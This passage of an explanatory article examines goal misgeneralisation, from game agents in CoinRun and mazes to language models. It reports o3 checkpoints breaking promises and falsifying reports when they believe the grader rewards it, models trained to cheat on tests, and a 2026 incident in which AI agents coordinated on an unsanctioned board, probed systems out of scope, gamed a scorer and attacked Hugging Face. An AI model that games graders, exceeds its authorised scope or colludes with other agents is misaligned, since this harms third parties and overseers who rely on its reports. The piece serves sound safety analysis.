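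A reward model learned from these preferences. It assigns a number to each step, and the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers run 1 to run 2 is

exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the numbers over each run. Sums of 3 and 1, for example, give a probability of about 88 per cent. The agent then finished its training in the original mazes with this model as its reward, or with an equal mixture of the model and the ordinary reward.

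With the reward model alone, the agent did better than the ordinary agent on test mazes at region sizes 2 to 7 and 9, and about equally well at three other sizes. It still earned the full reward in training. The improvement was largest at size 4. There was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, so even a reward model that valued only the cheese would have rewarded the agent for going to the corner. With large regions, the ordinary agent learned to find the cheese anyway.

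The comparison appears to use one agent per method and region size. An agent's goal can depend on the random seed, so some of the seven improvements could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them, though, because the advantage is consistent over six neighbouring sizes.

GPT-4 was better at judging maze runs than at solving mazes. Given 100 runs, half of them successful, it correctly said whether the run reached the cheese in 77, but it solved only 5 of 50 mazes itself, all of them needing three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a promising sign that a language model can supervise agents at tasks it cannot do. However, 77 per cent is not very reliable when guessing would give 50 per cent. The reward model partly compensated by making conservative predictions. When it predicted a clear preference, it agreed with GPT-4 at least 95 per cent of the time, but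 it missed almost half of GPT-4's clear preferences.

The prompt included the intended goal, which was for the mouse to get to the cheese in any kind of maze. GPT-4 did not infer this goal from the agent's behaviour. The extra information therefore came from the designer's description and GPT-4's ability to apply it to mazes where the agent had no reward.

A designer could also give such a description directly to the agent, as an instruction to get the coin. If the coin was always at the end of the level when the agent learned to follow the instruction, the agent could interpret "coin" as the end of the level. The instruction distinguishes getting the coin from reaching the end only if the agent has learned from other data, such as text or labelled pictures, that the word refers to the object.

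## What the game results imply for language models

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning too. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the model's outputs, and the score serves as the reward. The argument that such a model could fail as the CoinRun agent did has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training leaves several goals open, because more than one goal would earn the reward.
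2. The system keeps its skills in situations that did not occur in training.
3. It may therefore competently pursue an unintended goal in those situations.

The game experiments bear on different parts of this argument:

| Experiment | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|
| Coin or cheese moved | Several goals can fit the training reward, and skills can survive a change that researchers chose |
| Surplus keys, shields without monsters | An agent can keep part of a proxy goal that its training rewards contradicted |
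| Partner visiting spheres in the wrong order | Skills can survive in a more complex world, with worse results than random play |
| Image flipped or its contrast altered | Skills do not always survive |
| Coin moved in 2% of training levels | A little variation can make an unintended goal much less common |
| Two unfamiliar objects in a maze | Agents can have consistent preferences in situations that training did not cover |

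The conclusion is only that a system may learn an unintended goal when both premises hold. It could still learn the intended goal, depending on its inductive bias. The game experiments also used networks and inputs very different from those of a language model, so evidence from language models is more informative.

### Early examples

Shah and colleagues reported two cases in 2022. In one, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. In each sample, the model asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher also behaved correctly when an expression had one or three unknowns, but it asked redundant questions when there were none. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6, then answered 8 after the user replied "6".

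All ten samples fit both "ask for what is unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering". The example supports the first premise well, but it is weak evidence of a goal, because Gopher's weights did not change and it may just have copied the format of the samples, which all began with a question.

The other case was InstructGPT, an OpenAI model meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless. According to Shah and colleagues, its unintended goal was to be informative even when the information was harmful.

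### When the grader takes the place of the wall

During training, what the developers want and what the grader rewards usually coincide, as the coin and the end of the level did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about the grader, much as moving the coin separated it from the end of the level. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

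The researchers wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that treat a false claim as true. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers a behaviour f and the developer prefers its opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies do f:

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the developer prefers f.

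Using two copies matters because a single set of documents could make f more common just by mentioning it often.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3 model. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without that tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise, each from about 300 runs:

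| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew far more than chance could explain. A similar pattern appeared in a test about falsifying regulatory reports. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

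These results show that a model's apparent honesty can depend on what it believes the grader rewards. They come from one training run and from checkpoints without safety training, so they do not show how a released model would behave. It is also uncertain whether the behaviour should be classified as goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that a reward-seeking model could misgeneralise even if its grader had been perfect, for example where no grader is present. But if the grader rewarded dishonesty in training, part of the problem is a faulty reward.

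### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of task can change its behaviour on others. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's ordinary gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. They measured whether the models built lists in Python with a compact expression or a loop, a choice unrelated to cheating. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 for the one trained to cheat. A weaker cheating model based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

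Emergent misalignment occurs when training a language model on a narrow domain makes it behave badly in many others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses it alongside goal misgeneralisation and lists harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and reward hacking among the training data that have produced it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that even benign fine-tuning can stop a model from respecting privacy in context.

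Such cases support the first premise, since examples of bad advice on one subject fit both "give bad advice on this subject" and "give bad advice". But a model whose behaviour changes broadly is not necessarily pursuing a goal. A model that reveals private information after fine-tuning may have become worse at recognising what is private, which would be a capability failure.

### Whether language model agents have identifiable goals

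Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B acts towards the goal in its instructions, to reach a square in a grid. Besides the tests with keys described earlier, they ran it 10 times in each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes. The model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger and more crowded, as expected of an agent with the right goal but limited skill.

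When the key was useless, the model sometimes picked it up but still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs. "Reach the goal square" therefore describes its behaviour well, apart from a slight attraction to keys. The evidence for robust skills is weaker. Arghal and colleagues observed that language model agents, including frontier models, did poorly and often retraced their steps when they could see only part of a grid. They used fully visible grids partly because a failure in a partly visible one could come from a lack of skill.

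Højmark and colleagues tested their method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favoured. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had created the preferences and knew which candidates to compare.

### If the goal is stated in words

The CoinRun agent learned its goal from rewards alone, whereas a developer can tell a language model what to do. This is an advantage, but several of the models above failed despite clear instructions. Gopher was asked in its prompt to give the answer once all values were known, and GPT-OSS-20B was told what keys were for. In another example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers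 picked this example by hand, so it does not show how often this happens.

An instruction states what the user wants, but training determines how much weight the model gives it. Stating the grader's preference in words can also make a test unreliable. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised the conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user because they expected evaluators to reward that. They therefore changed the models' beliefs by training.

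The wording of a prompt can still have a large effect. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often its models compromise computer systems outside the scope of a task. In preliminary tests, the system prompt and surrounding software that customers use could reduce this rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI changed both together, so the effect of the prompt alone is unknown.

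Instructions may also help during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that using them to elicit a trait can suppress that trait at test time. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

### If training covers more situations

Language models train on far more varied material than a game agent does. A model trained on text about coins in pockets, fountains and museums is unlikely to confuse a coin with the end of a level. The game results support the idea that varied training helps, since moving the coin in some training levels greatly reduced this confusion. But other kinds of variety were not enough, since training on 100,000 CoinRun levels did not help when the coin was in the same place in all of them.

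Wider training may not remove reward-seeking at all. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model which correctly anticipates the grader earns a high reward in every graded situation, so training cannot penalise its strategy. In game terms, the goal "do what the grader rewards" has no regret on any level with a grader, so an adversary that searches for high regret would find nothing to correct, however many levels it could generate. This goal differs from the intended one only where the grader is absent or wrong, and there the reward provides no useful correction.

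More training tasks also mean more opportunities for mistakes in the reward. OpenAI says some of its training tasks are unsolvable because of unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors, which it finds hard to eliminate at such a large scale.

### If the proxies come from the architecture

Most of the game agents used small convolutional networks, which probably explains some of their preferences, such as the reliance on shape in Brown and Young's mazes. There is no reason to expect a language model to prefer crosses to red objects, or to have a goal like "move right".

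The argument depends only on the weaker claim that a language model has some inductive bias, which may favour an unintended goal. Gopher, o3 and the gpt-oss models are transformers, a different architecture from the game agents, and they also generalised in unintended ways. The objection does show that game results cannot predict which goal a language model will learn. Brown and Young found that early goals persist through later training. This may be more relevant to language models, because developers train them in several stages, but Brown and Young tested it only in mazes.

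### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research sent three people to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

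The instructions allowed each agent to exploit only one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The attack was skilful, so it was not a capability failure. It is harder to tell whether it was goal misgeneralisation, because that depends on how the reward in earlier training would have scored it.

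OpenAI classifies the behaviour as reward hacking, and its account of the training supports this. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Other agents earned rewards after probing systems they were not supposed to touch. OpenAI found that cheating and such probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the incident. In those episodes, agents were rewarded for conduct the designers did not want, whereas goal misgeneralisation, as Shah and colleagues describe it, occurs even when the feedback in training is correct.

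The agents' cooperation fits this explanation less well. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group, which an agent pursuing only its own score would have no reason to do. OpenAI believes that such cooperation began as a generalisation from training with an official collaboration tool, where helping other agents is beneficial. If so, it resembles goal misgeneralisation, because the goal of helping other agents matched the reward in training but not in the test, where the agents had separate tasks.

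One complication is that many of the agents that took these risks had little to lose, because they had almost used up their budgets or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. Another is that OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised communication channels in training and that training had reinforced this, so the reward may have been faulty for cooperation too.

The two investigations also describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI emphasises the agents' search for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, and add that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions.

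| What happened in earlier training | Best classification |
|---|---|
| Similar cheating and probing earned rewards | Reward hacking |
| Only legitimate cooperation earned rewards, and the agents extended it to unauthorised projects | Goal misgeneralisation |
| The agents learned to follow other agents' requests and mistook these for authorised instructions | Possibly neither, since the error may have been about who had authority |

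The public evidence best supports reward hacking as the explanation for the attempts to cheat on the test. It doesn't establish whether the cooperation was goal misgeneralisation, and a single label for the whole incident would hide this difference in the evidence. OpenAI's examples show that related conduct earned rewards, but they don't show how its training graders would have scored an agent for joining an attack on another company.

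Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether faulty rewards or goal misgeneralisation caused the misbehaviour, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how it arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to cover whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Training a similar model with the faulty rewards corrected would be a stronger test. If the new model still joined other agents' unauthorised projects, those rewards could not be the whole explanation, and goal misgeneralisation would become more likely.
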